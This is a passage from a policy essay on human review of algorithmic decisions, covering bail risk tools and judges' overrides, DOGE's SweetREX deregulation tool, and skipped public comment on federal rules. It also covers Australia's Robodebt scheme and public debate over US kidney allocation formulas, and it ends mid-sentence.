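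In a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, people who saw a risk score made better predictions than people who did not, but did worse than the score alone. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review this and later research in *Man and Machine* (2026) and conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They see little sign that judges rely on the tools too much, but warn that good studies cover only a few tools, nearly all in the United States.

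### Who overrides well?

A judge can override a risk tool because he or she thinks it is too strict in general, or because he or she thinks it is wrong about a particular defendant. The first is a disagreement about values, because how strict the tool should be depends on how much crime to risk for the sake of people's freedom. The second is a disagreement about a prediction, which can turn out right or wrong.

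Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, separate a judge's leniency from the judge's choice of whom to release. Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants, and 20% of those released miss a court date or get arrested again. The researchers estimate what would have happened if the algorithm had also released 80%, choosing those with the lowest scores. If only 17% of that group would have missed court or been arrested again, the judge's choices raised the rate by three percentage points. Leniency doesn't count against the judge, because the comparison holds the number of releases fixed.

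They applied this to 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. When they did so, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and nearly 70% did no better than random overrides would have. On average, their discretion raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

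The other 10%, about six judges, did better than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues report in the published version that these judges improved both accuracy and fairness. They were no more lenient or severe than their colleagues and had similar politics and experience, but were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They seem to have done better because of how they used facts that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the other judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which somebody else had allegedly committed a serious violent crime while on release.

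The researchers know roughly how many good judges there are, but their estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them reliably. A court would therefore struggle to let only the good judges override.

These judges had little opportunity to practise individual justice. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. The study is therefore much more relevant to the hurried reading of files that many institutions provide in practice than to a caseworker who telephones the applicant and listens.

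The judge in Dane County outperformed a risk tool while most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than one, most likely because the tools differed. Dane County's scores barely distinguished between defendants, whereas the mid-Atlantic city's predicted misconduct about as well as much more sophisticated algorithms. When a tool is poor, a reviewer has more mistakes to correct and fewer sound recommendations to wrongly override.

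Reviewers can sometimes tell when a tool is wrong. In 2020, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced incorrect risk scores for some families. The staff, who had other information about each family, were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong.

The most encouraging recent result comes from a study of debt collection cases in a Los Angeles court, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026). When a company sues someone for a debt and the person never responds, the court can issue a default judgment, which means it rules for the company without a trial. Only 6% of defendants in these cases respond, and the court's lawyers have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements. The researchers found that, of 188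 default judgments the court had granted, 4% had defects serious enough that the court should have refused them.

The team built an assistant that reads the documents, recommends an answer on whether each requirement is satisfied, and highlights the passage that supports its answer. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without it. Each student reviewed 12 cases. Those with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement. They caught most of its mistakes, but accepted some that students working alone would have avoided. On six of the seven requirements, they were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone.

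The students were new to the task and had up to ten minutes per case, so experienced staff with four minutes might do better or worse. Review worked here because a student could check the date of a debtor's last payment in seconds by reading the highlighted line, whereas a judge can't look up whether a defendant will come to court next month. California's legislature had also decided what a debt collector must prove, so the students needed to be careful but didn't have to decide how to balance creditors against debtors.

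The assistant ran on GPT-4.1, and newer models will presumably make fewer mistakes. That would help debtors but make the reviewer's job harder to do well. If 2% of recommendations were wrong, a reviewer would reduce errors only if they were more than 49 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a sound one.

### Deferring too much and overriding badly

Some researchers worry that reviewers agree with machines too readily, while others find that judges reject more than half of a tool's recommendations to detain. The same person can reject many recommendations and still defer too readily to the machine. Recruiters in the Commission's study disagreed with their model almost half the time, but the model still changed which gender they favoured.

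Incentives probably explain part of the difference. A reviewer with no strong opinion has little reason to risk blame by disagreeing with the system, while one who cares about something the system leaves out has a reason to override it. The judges Angelova and colleagues studied could also override it for any reason, unlike a caseworker whose manager checks every override.

Either habit can defeat the values a system was supposed to serve. Suppose residents have debated the benefits office's threshold and agreed that the office should investigate only files with more than an 80% chance of error. A caseworker who always agrees with the model will generally follow that decision, but will also investigate the claimant whose suspicious transfer was a funeral collection, which the residents would surely not have wanted. A caseworker who overrides freely might spare that claimant but then, on a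 hunch, open 20 files the residents had chosen to leave alone.

If an analyst sets a harsh threshold without asking anyone, a caseworker who overrides freely might soften it, but only for claimants who happen to get that caseworker and make a good impression.

### Workload, habit and the screen

A reviewer's decision to override a recommendation can depend on factors unrelated to the person whose case it is. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) treats overrides as limited, since each one may use up a scarce place or attract a manager's attention. Suppose a housing caseworker can make only one more override in the last two days of the week. The best policy is to use it today only if it would do more good than the caseworker expects from saving it until tomorrow. A family's chance of getting the override therefore depends partly on who else might apply.

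The three researchers compared this model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis. When people moved out and freed places in a programme, caseworkers used more of their overrides to place people there. Overrides were also most common on Mondays and early in the financial year. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers reconstructed the standard rule from past decisions and no AI system was advising the caseworkers. Staffing and the timing of new arrivals could also explain the Monday peak, but it seems unlikely to reflect a change in the caseworkers' values.

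Reviewers also change with experience. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, describe three ways in which this can happen. People may come to trust a system too much, grow tired of its warnings and ignore them, or gradually learn when it is reliable. They divide a system's total effect after a period of use, $\tau$, into two parts:

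$$\tau = \delta + \Delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the effect of seeing the advice for the first time, and $\Delta$ is the extra effect of being used to it. If a tool first makes reviewers 4 percentage points more accurate, but habit then lowers their accuracy by 6 points, they end up 2 points less accurate than they were without it. A one-afternoon experiment would detect only the initial improvement.

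Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. In Dane County, the same official saw the scores in some cases and not in others, so habits formed in one set of cases could have affected decisions in the other. An early analysis found no sign of this, but the test may have been too weak to detect it. Judges in Virginia seem to have lost interest in the scores, which suggests that habit doesn't always lead to greater deference.

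What reviewers see on the screen also affects their decisions. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received an explicit recommendation in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright thinks this is because judges are less exposed to blame for a mistake if they followed official advice, which resembles Stevenson and Doleac's explanation of the shorter sentences in Virginia. Whoever decides which scores produce a recommendation to release therefore has some power over the judge, even though the judge remains free to disagree.

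Good design can make disagreement easier. Worledge and colleagues showed quotations from the case files because earlier studies had found that a fluent explanation can lead people to trust a wrong answer, while evidence they can check makes them less likely to accept it. This works when the problem is a missing signature, but it is harder to see what an office could highlight to help a caseworker decide whether the office's threshold is too harsh.

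### Why accuracy is an imperfect measure of values

All these error rates depend on somebody's definition of an error. If every override by the reviewer who raised the total from 100 errors to 115 cancelled an investigation, then 30 people with nothing wrong in their files escaped a needless investigation, and 45 files with real errors went unexamined. The reviewer did harm if the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, but did good if a needless investigation is more than 1.5 times as bad as a missed error, because $30 \times 1.5 = 45$. Ben-Michael and colleagues' method lets the user choose how much worse one mistake is than the other before comparing judges with machines.

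Bail researchers can see whether released defendants got into trouble, but not what jailed defendants would have done if released. They have to estimate that, for example by comparing strict and lenient judges who received similar cases. Even for released defendants, arrest records are only a rough guide to crime, because they depend partly on where the police look.

Angelova and colleagues could treat misconduct as the right measure because the law in the city they studied required bail judges to consider only that. They acknowledge that if some judges pursued other aims anyway, part of their apparent failure might not come from poor prediction. The results were similar across races, ages and types of charge, which makes hidden aims a less likely explanation. But this doesn't show that the legal aim is the only one worth having. A judge who released a mother to keep her children out of care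 would count as less accurate if the mother later missed a court date.

In Virginia, other aims clearly mattered. The score for nonviolent offenders added 13 points for being under 30 but only nine for having been in prison or jail five or more times as an adult. This made sense statistically, because young people reoffend more often. Judges nevertheless tended to spare defendants under 23, in keeping with a long tradition of regarding the young as less to blame. The tool still increased young defendants' chance of going to prison or jail by 4 percentage points relative to older ones, but Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the increase would have been 15 points if judges had fully followed it. In the 2024 version of their paper, they describe the pattern of departures as "suggestive of alternative objectives" and add that strictly following the tool would have sent fewer people to prison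 overall but led to longer sentences for the young.

Judges' freedom to depart from the scores also contributed to racial disparities, which grew in the courts where the scores had most influence. Judges were more likely to be lenient to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores. Most people would want judges to keep sparing teenagers and stop favouring white defendants, but they could not reach that conclusion by counting how many people reoffended.

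## What is lost when public consultation is cut short or skipped

Before a government writes a rule on whether courts should be more lenient with young people, it can ask the public. American federal agencies have had to consult the public on many of their rules since 1946. In 2025 and 2026, the Trump administration looked for ways to shorten or skip that step while introducing AI to select rules for repeal and draft new ones. It promised that staff would make the decisions. A decade earlier, Australia had removed staff from most decisions about welfare debts. The two cases help show what consultation provides and how much of that a careful official could provide instead.

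### How notice and comment works

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 established a process called notice and comment. An agency publishes a proposed rule, and anyone may comment on it, usually for 30 to 60 days. The agency must answer the significant objections when it publishes the final rule. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) explains that an agency must normally follow the same steps to repeal a rule, and that people can sue if it does not.

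Suppose a federal benefits office proposed a regulation under which it would investigate every file that a model gave more than a 25% chance of containing an error. During the public comment period, a claimants' group might object that the model wrongly flags irregular wages as hidden income. The office could keep the threshold anyway, but it would have to explain why in print, and a court could strike down the rule if the office ignored the objection.

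A real benefits office might not have to consult the public, because the Act exempts rules about "public property, loans, grants, benefits, or contracts". The Department of Health and Human Services promised in 1971 not to use that exemption, but withdrew the promise in March 2025, saying the extra consultation was costly and made the department slow to adapt. Any agency may also skip public comment for "good cause", which courts have mostly treated as an exception for emergencies.

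The full procedure can be slow. In Caputo's example, changing a single number, the federal limit on fine particles in the air, took three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page preamble. An administration that wants to change thousands of rules in four years has a reason to look for something faster.

### SweetREX and the "default case"

In 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk led until that May, pitched an AI tool called SweetREX to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). In slides that the Washington Post (2025) obtained, DOGE proposed using this kind of tool to analyse about 200,000 federal regulations and estimated that the government could cut 100,000 of them.

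The campaign group Democracy Forward used freedom of information requests to obtain the instructions and slides in HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026). The documents describe a spreadsheet with one section of a regulation in each row. The tool compares each section with the statute behind it and recommends keeping it or deleting all or part of it. A staff member then agrees, disagrees or excludes the section from the exercise, and lawyers review the result. The tool then drafts the legal documents.

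DOGE told staff that they would "make all the decisions", but the instructions also described the proposed eliminations as "the default case". Reviewers who wanted to keep a section the tool considered unnecessary had to write three or four sentences explaining why, while those who wanted to delete a section the tool would have kept needed only about one. A reviewer with 200 sections marked for deletion could accept them all without writing anything, but would have to write 150 to 200 sentences to save 50 of them. People already tend to defer to a machine's advice, and this arrangement made it more work to overrule the tool to keep a section than to delete one.

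It is reasonable to expect officials to explain why they want to keep a rule that Congress did not require. But people rely on rules, and deleting one can hurt them as much as imposing one. According to FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, HUD's regulations cover matters such as sex discrimination in mortgage assistance and legal aid in foreclosure cases.

SweetREX uses a general-purpose language model, mainly Google's Gemini, for a narrow job, according to WIRED's *A DOGE AI Tool Called SweetREX Is Coming to Slash US Government*. It follows written instructions and has no objective function of the kind used to rank files in a benefits office. The instructions include nine criteria, such as whether a regulation's costs to private parties appear to outweigh its public benefits and whether it places "undue burdens" on small businesses.

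The published criteria give no weights to costs and benefits, so the model has to balance them in each case. That balance may also vary, since *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) points out that a language model can answer the same question differently on different occasions. The slide on what DOGE fed into the model lists statutes and other legal texts, but no evidence about what a rule costs or whom it protects. A reviewer who disagreed with the model about costs and benefits would therefore have had little to check its judgment against.

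DOGE also planned to have the tool read the public's comments. One slide estimated that lawyers needed ten hours per section of a regulation to analyse and answer 100,000 or more comments, and that the tool would cut this to 12 minutes. FedScoop reported a drop from 36 hours to 2.4, which may be the total for several stages. For a proposal with only one section, even ten hours would allow about a third of a second per comment. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that DOGE's assumptions were "wildly incorrect", because this work often took weeks even when the department was in a hurry.

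### What is known about its use

Spreadsheets of recommended deletions were circulating at HUD by late May and early June 2025, according to Democracy Forward's *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions*. DOGE said in its slides that HUD had used the DOGE tool to make "decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections", according to *Doge reportedly using AI tool to create ‘delete list’ of federal regulations*.

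Nobody outside the government has been able to connect these decisions to a repeal. A person familiar with the records told FedScoop that one could not tell from them, or from the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules, whether HUD had changed any rule because of SweetREX. HUD's public inventory of its AI systems does not list the tool, and the department did not answer FedScoop's questions. Late in 2026, FedScoop's *Watchdog links HUD workforce cuts to delayed tech services* reported that it was still unclear whether HUD had ever used the tool. It also reported that HUD cut its workforce by 29% in 2025, so any review would have fallen to fewer people.

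The records are therefore good evidence of what DOGE told reviewers to do, but weak evidence of what happened to any regulation. A tenant who suspected that a protection had been removed because an AI tool recommended it would have had no way to find out.

### Drafting transport rules with Gemini

The Department of Transportation planned to use AI to write rules. ProPublica reported that more than 100 employees attended a demonstration in December 2025, where the presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. At a later meeting, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and added, "We want good enough." One employee concluded that the staff's job would be to proofread. Another said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

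This plan is easier to defend than it sounds because a draft is only a proposal. If Gemini overlooks a problem with a pipeline valve, engineers may notice it during the comment period. But a department that publishes "good enough" drafts depends more on those engineers' comments, and it needs staff with time to understand them. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees in a year, including more than 100 lawyers. Ascher argues that agencies should generate no more text than their staff can properly check.

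### Repeal without comment

In April 2025, President Trump told agencies to repeal "facially unlawful" rules without public comment where the good cause exception allowed it (The White House, *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations*). He argued that keeping an unlawful rule is against the public interest, and that comment is unnecessary when a Supreme Court ruling requires repeal. As with HUD's spreadsheet, keeping a rule took extra work, because an agency that initially flagged a rule and then decided not to repeal it had to explain why in a one-page summary. In October 2025, the White House budget office went further and told agencies to presume that consultation requirements did not apply to deregulation, according to Yale Journal on Regulation's *Trump Regulatory Policy* (2025).

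The president's argument is convincing when a court has already ruled against the regulation, because no comment could save it and inviting comments would waste everyone's time. A contributor to the Yale Journal on Regulation thinks the wider campaign may also succeed in court. But Hart-Curran and Kranz point out that an agency often still has choices after it decides that a ruling about something else casts doubt on one of its rules. Outsiders have something to say about those choices, such as whether to repeal only part of the rule or give people who relied on it time to adjust.

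Few agencies have used this argument so far, though agencies have skipped public comment on other grounds. Hart-Curran and Kranz cite a Union of Concerned Scientists count, which found that the administration skipped notice and comment for about 31% of its final rules between January 20 and July 31, 2025. That percentage alone proves little, because the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that agencies published no proposal for about 35% of major rules and 44% of other rules between 2003 and 2010. Many of those rules were routine, so which rules an agency exempts matters more than how many.

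Democrats have taken shortcuts too. In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, ruled against the Biden administration for issuing energy rules on cooking appliances, including gas stoves, without first asking for public comment.

### The defence that officials stay in control

Supporters of these plans can say that AI only does the research and typing. Trump won an election after promising to cut regulation, HUD's own staff and lawyers decide what to delete, and the White House reviews the result. The SweetREX instructions tell reviewers to recommend the full procedure for any deletion that "might be controversial, impactful, or needs public feedback". On this view, the public loses nothing and gets the results sooner.

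This is a good defence as long as the comment stage remains. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which favours deregulation, called DOGE's insistence that staff decide "a sage warning" but asked whether agencies would heed it. If an agency deletes a rule on SweetREX's advice without public comment, the reviewer and the lawyers are the last people who can object before the rule is removed. No public evidence shows that HUD has done this. But the instructions let reviewers recommend procedures faster than the normal one, and a reviewer who thinks a deletion is routine may not know whom it affects.

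### Robodebt

Australia ran the Robodebt scheme from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare overpayments. Benefits depended on a person's earnings each fortnight, but the government compared the earnings people reported with tax records that typically gave a total for the whole year. When the figures did not match and the person did not supply other evidence, a computer spread the yearly total evenly over the fortnights.

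Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, which is A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. She then loses her job, claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports that she is earning nothing. The computer calculates

$$\frac{\text{A\$}26{,}000}{26} = \text{A\$}1{,}000$$

and treats her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had no pay.

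Suppose a simplified benefit pays A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150. Someone who earns A$1,000 in a fortnight loses A$425 of it and should receive A$125. The computer therefore calculates that the government overpaid her by A$425 in each of 13 fortnights and demands A$5,525, although she owes nothing. Averaging is reliable only for people who earn about the same every fortnight, which people who move on and off benefits seldom do.

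Before Robodebt, officials used averaging on a much smaller scale and often checked with employers first. Under Robodebt, people had to find the evidence themselves, sometimes payslips from jobs they had left years earlier. According to the Federal Court, the government wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

Correcting this took years. Lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 that debts calculated this way would not comply with the law. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, rejected debts based on averaging. The government neither appealed nor stopped the scheme. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people with similar debts could not easily learn of his decisions. The government did not concede that such a debt was invalid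 until November 2019, in a case that Deanna Amato had brought in the Federal Court. It announced refunds in 2020. In 2023 a Royal Commission, an independent public inquiry, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

The people who received the letters needed somebody with power over the scheme to listen to them. Nobody needed a better explanation of the algorithm, which was simple enough for a schoolchild to follow.

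### What only the people affected know

Waiters, students and farm workers could have told the scheme's designers that casual pay varies from one fortnight to the next. Local knowledge like this is the most obvious benefit of consultation.

A conscientious reviewer can provide some of the knowledge that public consultation would have produced. Robodebt's own staff noticed that the scheme was raising wrongful debts, and one compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, warned senior managers. The scheme continued anyway, and Taylor had no way to make anyone act on what she knew. A court may strike down a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection made during notice and comment, but an agency usually faces no such penalty for ignoring its own employee.

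HUD's reviewers were in a worse position than Taylor. A compliance officer sees a person's file and can call an employer, whereas a HUD reviewer sees the text of a regulation. An experienced reviewer may remember why the department adopted it, but is unlikely to know that, say, a legal aid office in Ohio uses one of its clauses every week.

### Reasons that outsiders can check

Reviewers can also put reasons on the record. HUD told its staff that their explanations for disagreeing with SweetREX would be used in drafting the public documents. When staff agreed with the tool, the reasons would normally come from the tool. Either way, no one would have to answer a tenant's objection unless the department had invited it.

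Even when an agency invites comments, somebody has to find the important ones. Suppose 100,000 people write in about a deletion, and 50 of them point out that it would remove a protection on which disabled tenants depend. The AI's summary leaves this out. An official checks the summary by reading 500 comments at random. Each of the 50 has a 99.5% chance of not being in the sample, so the chance that the official sees none of them is about

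$$0.995^{50} \approx 0.78$$

The official would need to read about 5,800 comments to have a 95% chance of seeing even one. Ascher makes the point more generally that a summary of comments may be hard to validate without redoing the original work.

As a remedy, Ascher suggests testing the AI on old consultations where the agency already knows which comments mattered. A current model may well miss fewer points than an exhausted team of lawyers. If so, AI makes consultation cheaper and weakens the case for skipping it. The public could also use AI to examine an agency's decisions, as Caputo hopes, but only if the agency has had to write down its reasons.

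### Stopping harm before it starts

In May 2025 the Department of Energy issued four direct final rules to weaken protections against discrimination. Such rules take effect automatically unless the agency receives objections. The department received more than 70,000 responses. By September it had withdrawn one rule and delayed the other three, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Agencies Lean Into Shortcuts for Public Comment Process* (2025). The responses may not have been the only reason, but people objected before anyone lost a protection.

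Under an interim final rule, an agency acts first and takes comments afterwards. The Environmental Protection Agency used one in July 2025 to give oil and gas companies more time to meet limits on methane and other pollutants. Environmental groups sued. In December the agency answered the comments and issued a final version, and the court then dismissed the case against the interim rule as moot. In a similar case about steel plants, an appeals court held in July 2026 that it could offer "no meaningful relief" even if the agency had been wrong to skip comment. Courts may treat the lack of earlier comment as a harmless error once an agency has taken these later steps (Congressional Research Service, 2025), but skipping it may still have harmed people who live near the wells.

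A human reviewer can help most here. An officer who telephoned the woman's employer before sending the letter would have prevented the A$5,525 debt. A rule requiring such a call before any debt notice was sent would have prevented much of the harm of Robodebt, even without public consultation. Requiring only a signature would not have been enough, because an officer instructed to use averaging whenever payslips were missing could have reviewed every file and still sent the same letters.

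### Consent and second thoughts

However careful they are, reviewers cannot consent on other people's behalf. Notice and comment does not obtain consent either, since an agency may reject all 70,000 comments if it gives adequate reasons. If the public consents to a rule in any sense, it does so through the legislature, so skipping comment does less harm to consent than defenders of comment sometimes imply.

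Robodebt bypassed the legislature as well. Parliament had based benefits on what people earned in each fortnight. Officials advised early on that the plan would need a change in the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet said it would not. To use averaging lawfully, a minister would have had to ask Parliament to let the government treat people as having earned money in weeks when they had earned none, and such a bill would very likely have met opposition.

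Comment procedures also do little to help people revise their values. If people form their values partly by deliberating, they need to hear from one another, but most commenters write to an agency that has already drafted its rule and never reply to each other. Skipping the comment period therefore removes a small chance that someone will change their mind, most likely one of the officials who have to read the objections.

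Reviewers can also come to doubt the goal they were given. After reading several hundred housing rules, a HUD employee might begin to question whether the department should be trying to remove "unnecessary burdens" at all. But the instructions had already set that goal, and the spreadsheet was for recording views on each section. The employee could mark every row "disagree" and the department would still be reviewing its rules with the same goal.

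### Who writes the comments?

Critics could object that comment procedures mainly serve people who can afford lawyers. In a 2006 study of nearly 1,700 comments on more than 30 American rules from 1994 to 2001, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee found that agencies appeared to change final rules to suit businesses but not other interest groups. People who are behind on the rent are unlikely to read the Federal Register. A caseworker who meets claimants every day may understand their interests better than anyone could by reading comments.

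Well-funded groups can also use the procedure to defeat rules that would help everyone else. In 2024 the Department of Transportation adopted a rule that would have made airlines show baggage and other fees more clearly. The airlines sued, and in 2026 the Fifth Circuit struck down the rule because the department had not let people comment on a study central to it. The court had good grounds, since the department conceded the violation. But passengers lost a useful rule because of a right that only the airlines had much reason, or enough money, to enforce.

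Skipping public comment does not fix these serious faults. Companies that employ lobbyists can still meet officials in private, where tenants and claimants are even less likely to be present and nobody has to publish a response. Oil and gas companies got their extra time to cut methane without a comment period first. A public file at least lets a journalist or a judge see what each party asked for.

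The objection better supports seeking out people who do not write in. After Robodebt, the Royal Commission recommended that the government consult the main welfare advocacy groups before changing the social security system, and consider setting up a group to report on what it is like to claim benefits. Advocacy groups can find lawyers and meet deadlines, but they may still misjudge what claimants want. To hear from casual workers themselves, the government would probably have had to ask people queuing at its own welfare offices how often their pay changed.

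## What public participation changed where it was tried

Amsterdam consulted welfare recipients before it tried its welfare model on real applications, and American transplant officials argued with patients and doctors for about ten years over a formula for allocating kidneys. Both started with a goal that their experts considered reasonable. The transplant officials gave theirs up after public meetings, while Amsterdam kept its goal, changed some details, and dropped the project only when the model did badly in a live trial.

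### Seattle's committee of laypeople

An early American attempt to put the public in the reviewer's role involved kidney dialysis. In 1960 Belding Scribner, a doctor in Seattle, made a Teflon tube that could stay in a patient's arm, so that a dialysis machine could clean the blood of someone with kidney failure repeatedly for years. Scribner had four machines and far more dying patients than he could treat. He thought doctors were experts on medicine but had no special authority on ethics, so he and the local medical society asked a committee that included a minister, a housewife and a banker to choose which patients to treat.

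David G. Robinson, who has written a history of kidney allocation, describes what followed in a Russell Sage Foundation interview, *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*. The committee worked anonymously from a file on each patient and had no clear rules for choosing between patients. Some reports suggested that it favoured men who supported families. One critic wrote that the region was "no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys", and a public outcry ended the experiment. The members were ordinary citizens with no machine to defer to, but they lacked the public's authority because nobody outside the committee had agreed on what they should look for.

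In the early 1970s, Congress avoided this choice by paying for dialysis for everyone who needed it. It couldn't do the same for transplants, because donated kidneys are scarce however much the government spends. About 100,000 Americans are waiting for an organ, and a fifth of dialysis patients die within their first year of treatment.

### Maximising years of life

A 1984 law made donated organs a national resource that nobody may sell. When a kidney becomes available, software ranks the waiting patients, and the first patient's transplant team accepts or declines the offer. Blood type, immune compatibility and distance rule out many patients, but far more remain than one kidney can help, so the ranking depends partly on a moral choice.

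By the early 2000s the software often gave a young donor's kidney to an old patient with few years left, or an old donor's kidney to a young patient who would soon need another. According to Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020), the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the nonprofit organisation that ran the system, began rewriting the formula in 2003. The early work concentrated on "life years from transplant", or LYFT. In simplified form, patient $i$ gets the score

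$$G_i = T_i - D_i$$

where $T_i$ is how many more years the patient would probably live with the kidney and $D_i$ is how many without it. The kidney goes to the patient with the highest score.

Suppose a 25-year-old would live 35 more years with the kidney and 15 on dialysis, while a 65-year-old would live 11 with it and 5 on dialysis. Their scores are 20 and 6. The older patient can't catch up by waiting, because the score usually falls with age. With so many people on the list, there will nearly always be somebody younger.

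Robinson says the idea of rewarding long survival was especially popular among doctors, who thought it fair to count a year of life the same for everyone. At public meetings, people objected that it would exclude many older patients altogether. It would also hurt people who had already had worse medical care. Kidney failure is three or four times as common among Black Americans as among white Americans, partly because of diabetes, high blood pressure and poor access to doctors. A formula that rewards long survival can give patients lower priority because of the same disadvantages that damaged their kidneys.

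Both objections are about values and would apply even if the survival estimates were correct. With a better prediction of $T_i$, the 65-year-old would still have been shut out.

### Ten years of argument

UNOS published a life-years proposal in 2008 and later replaced it with a plan based mainly on age. The youngest fifth of kidneys would go to the youngest fifth of patients. The rest would go to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. The plan would have improved older patients' chances, but the federal government argued that it broke the law against age discrimination. A patient with an inherited kidney disease made a similar point. They had kept their kidneys working longer by living healthily, and would now rank lower on the list because they had grown older in the meantime.

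The rules that followed in late 2014 were a compromise. They use age, time on dialysis, diabetes and any earlier transplant to estimate how long each patient is likely to live after a transplant. The fifth of patients expected to live longest get priority for the fifth of kidneys likely to last longest. Beyond that, points largely determine the order. Patients get one point for each year of waiting and four for having donated an organ. A patient whose immune system would attack almost every donor's kidney gets about 200 points, because a suitable kidney may turn up only once.

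In *Voices in the Code* (2022), Robinson describes how patients, surgeons, data scientists, public officials and advocates took part over the decade. He admires the process but admits that nobody got exactly what they wanted. In the interview, he says that democracy, when it succeeds, is "a hot mess" that leads to a compromise people can tolerate until they improve it.

It is harder to say how much of the change was due to the public. The meetings seem to have been decisive against the life-years formula, but the government's lawyers stopped the age-based plan, with some support from patients. Robinson drew on archives and interviews with participants, including the surgeon who chaired the committee. Participants know the most about what happened, but they have reasons to remember the process favorably.

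After the kidney allocation rules changed in 2014, access to transplants became more equal between ethnic groups and improved for patients who are hard to match. Big differences between regions remained, and the new rules did not get hospitals to use more of the kidneys they tend to turn down. These results followed the new formula as a whole, so nobody can say which of them a quicker process run by experts would have missed.

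Years of meetings also left some large questions almost untouched, including the boundaries between transplant territories. Waiting times could be 20 times as long in one territory as in another, but Stanford HAI reports that people paid less attention to the boundaries than to fairness between groups. In 2017 Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who urgently needed a lung, sued because a lung from just across the state border would have gone to a New Jersey resident in less need. UNOS then replaced the fixed boundaries with distances from the donor's hospital.

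The formula also did not decide who joins the waiting list. Regulators grade transplant centres on survival, so a centre may hesitate to accept a patient with nobody at home to help them recover. One surgeon told a meeting Robinson attended, "I can't afford to be a 95% surgeon in a 97% world." At the time, Medicare also stopped paying for many patients' anti-rejection drugs after three years, and some lost their new kidneys because they could not afford the medicine. Even a perfectly fair ranking of the waiting list would not have helped these patients or the people who never got onto the list.

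### A single weighted score

The 2014 rules sort patients into categories, and someone in a lower category can't overtake someone in a higher one however long they wait. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the national rules, has been working on a replacement called continuous distribution. Every consideration would add to one score:

$$\text{Score}_i = \sum_k w_k\,r_{ik}$$

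Here $r_{ik}$ rates patient $i$ from 0 to 1 on consideration $k$, such as waiting time, and $w_k$ is its weight.

OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata Update* follows a 2021 concept paper and a 2022 request for feedback. During that work, the kidney and pancreas committees asked the public to compare considerations two at a time and say how much more one mattered than the other. If someone answered that waiting time matters twice as much as survival, and survival three times as much as distance, the weights would be 60%, 30% and 10%. The committees could then combine many people's weights. Larkin and White's *Update on Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata* (2022) opened the developing plan to eight more weeks of comment.

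This is easier than asking people to invent a formula, but it has the weakness that Boston discovered with its school timetable. Hardly anyone who says that waiting matters "twice as much" knows which patients will get fewer kidneys as a result. The public's answers did not settle the weights. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Update, Summer 2024* (Temple, 2024) has more than 30 pages on efficiency and lists new goals for a "re-optimization" of the weights. *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (Temple, 2025) again lists modelling goals beside recently optimised weights.

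This amounts to choosing the results first and then searching for weights that produce them. Dimitris Bertsimas, who helped develop the new tools, also worked on Boston's timetable. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* (Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, notes that policymakers' analytical tools had advanced little since computer simulation arrived in 1995. Modelling makes the consequences much clearer, but it moves the important choice from the weights, on which the public had in a way voted, to the goals that a committee gives the modellers.

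In 2025 the plan went out for comment again. People broadly supported the idea, but OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025) records one person's objection that it closely resembled LYFT, which the community had already rejected. Whether that is true depends on the weights. Take a score made up only of survival, with a weight of $s$ percent, and waiting time, with the remaining $100 - s$ percent. A young patient rates 0.9 on survival and 0.2 on waiting, and an older one rates 0.3 and 0.8. Their scores are

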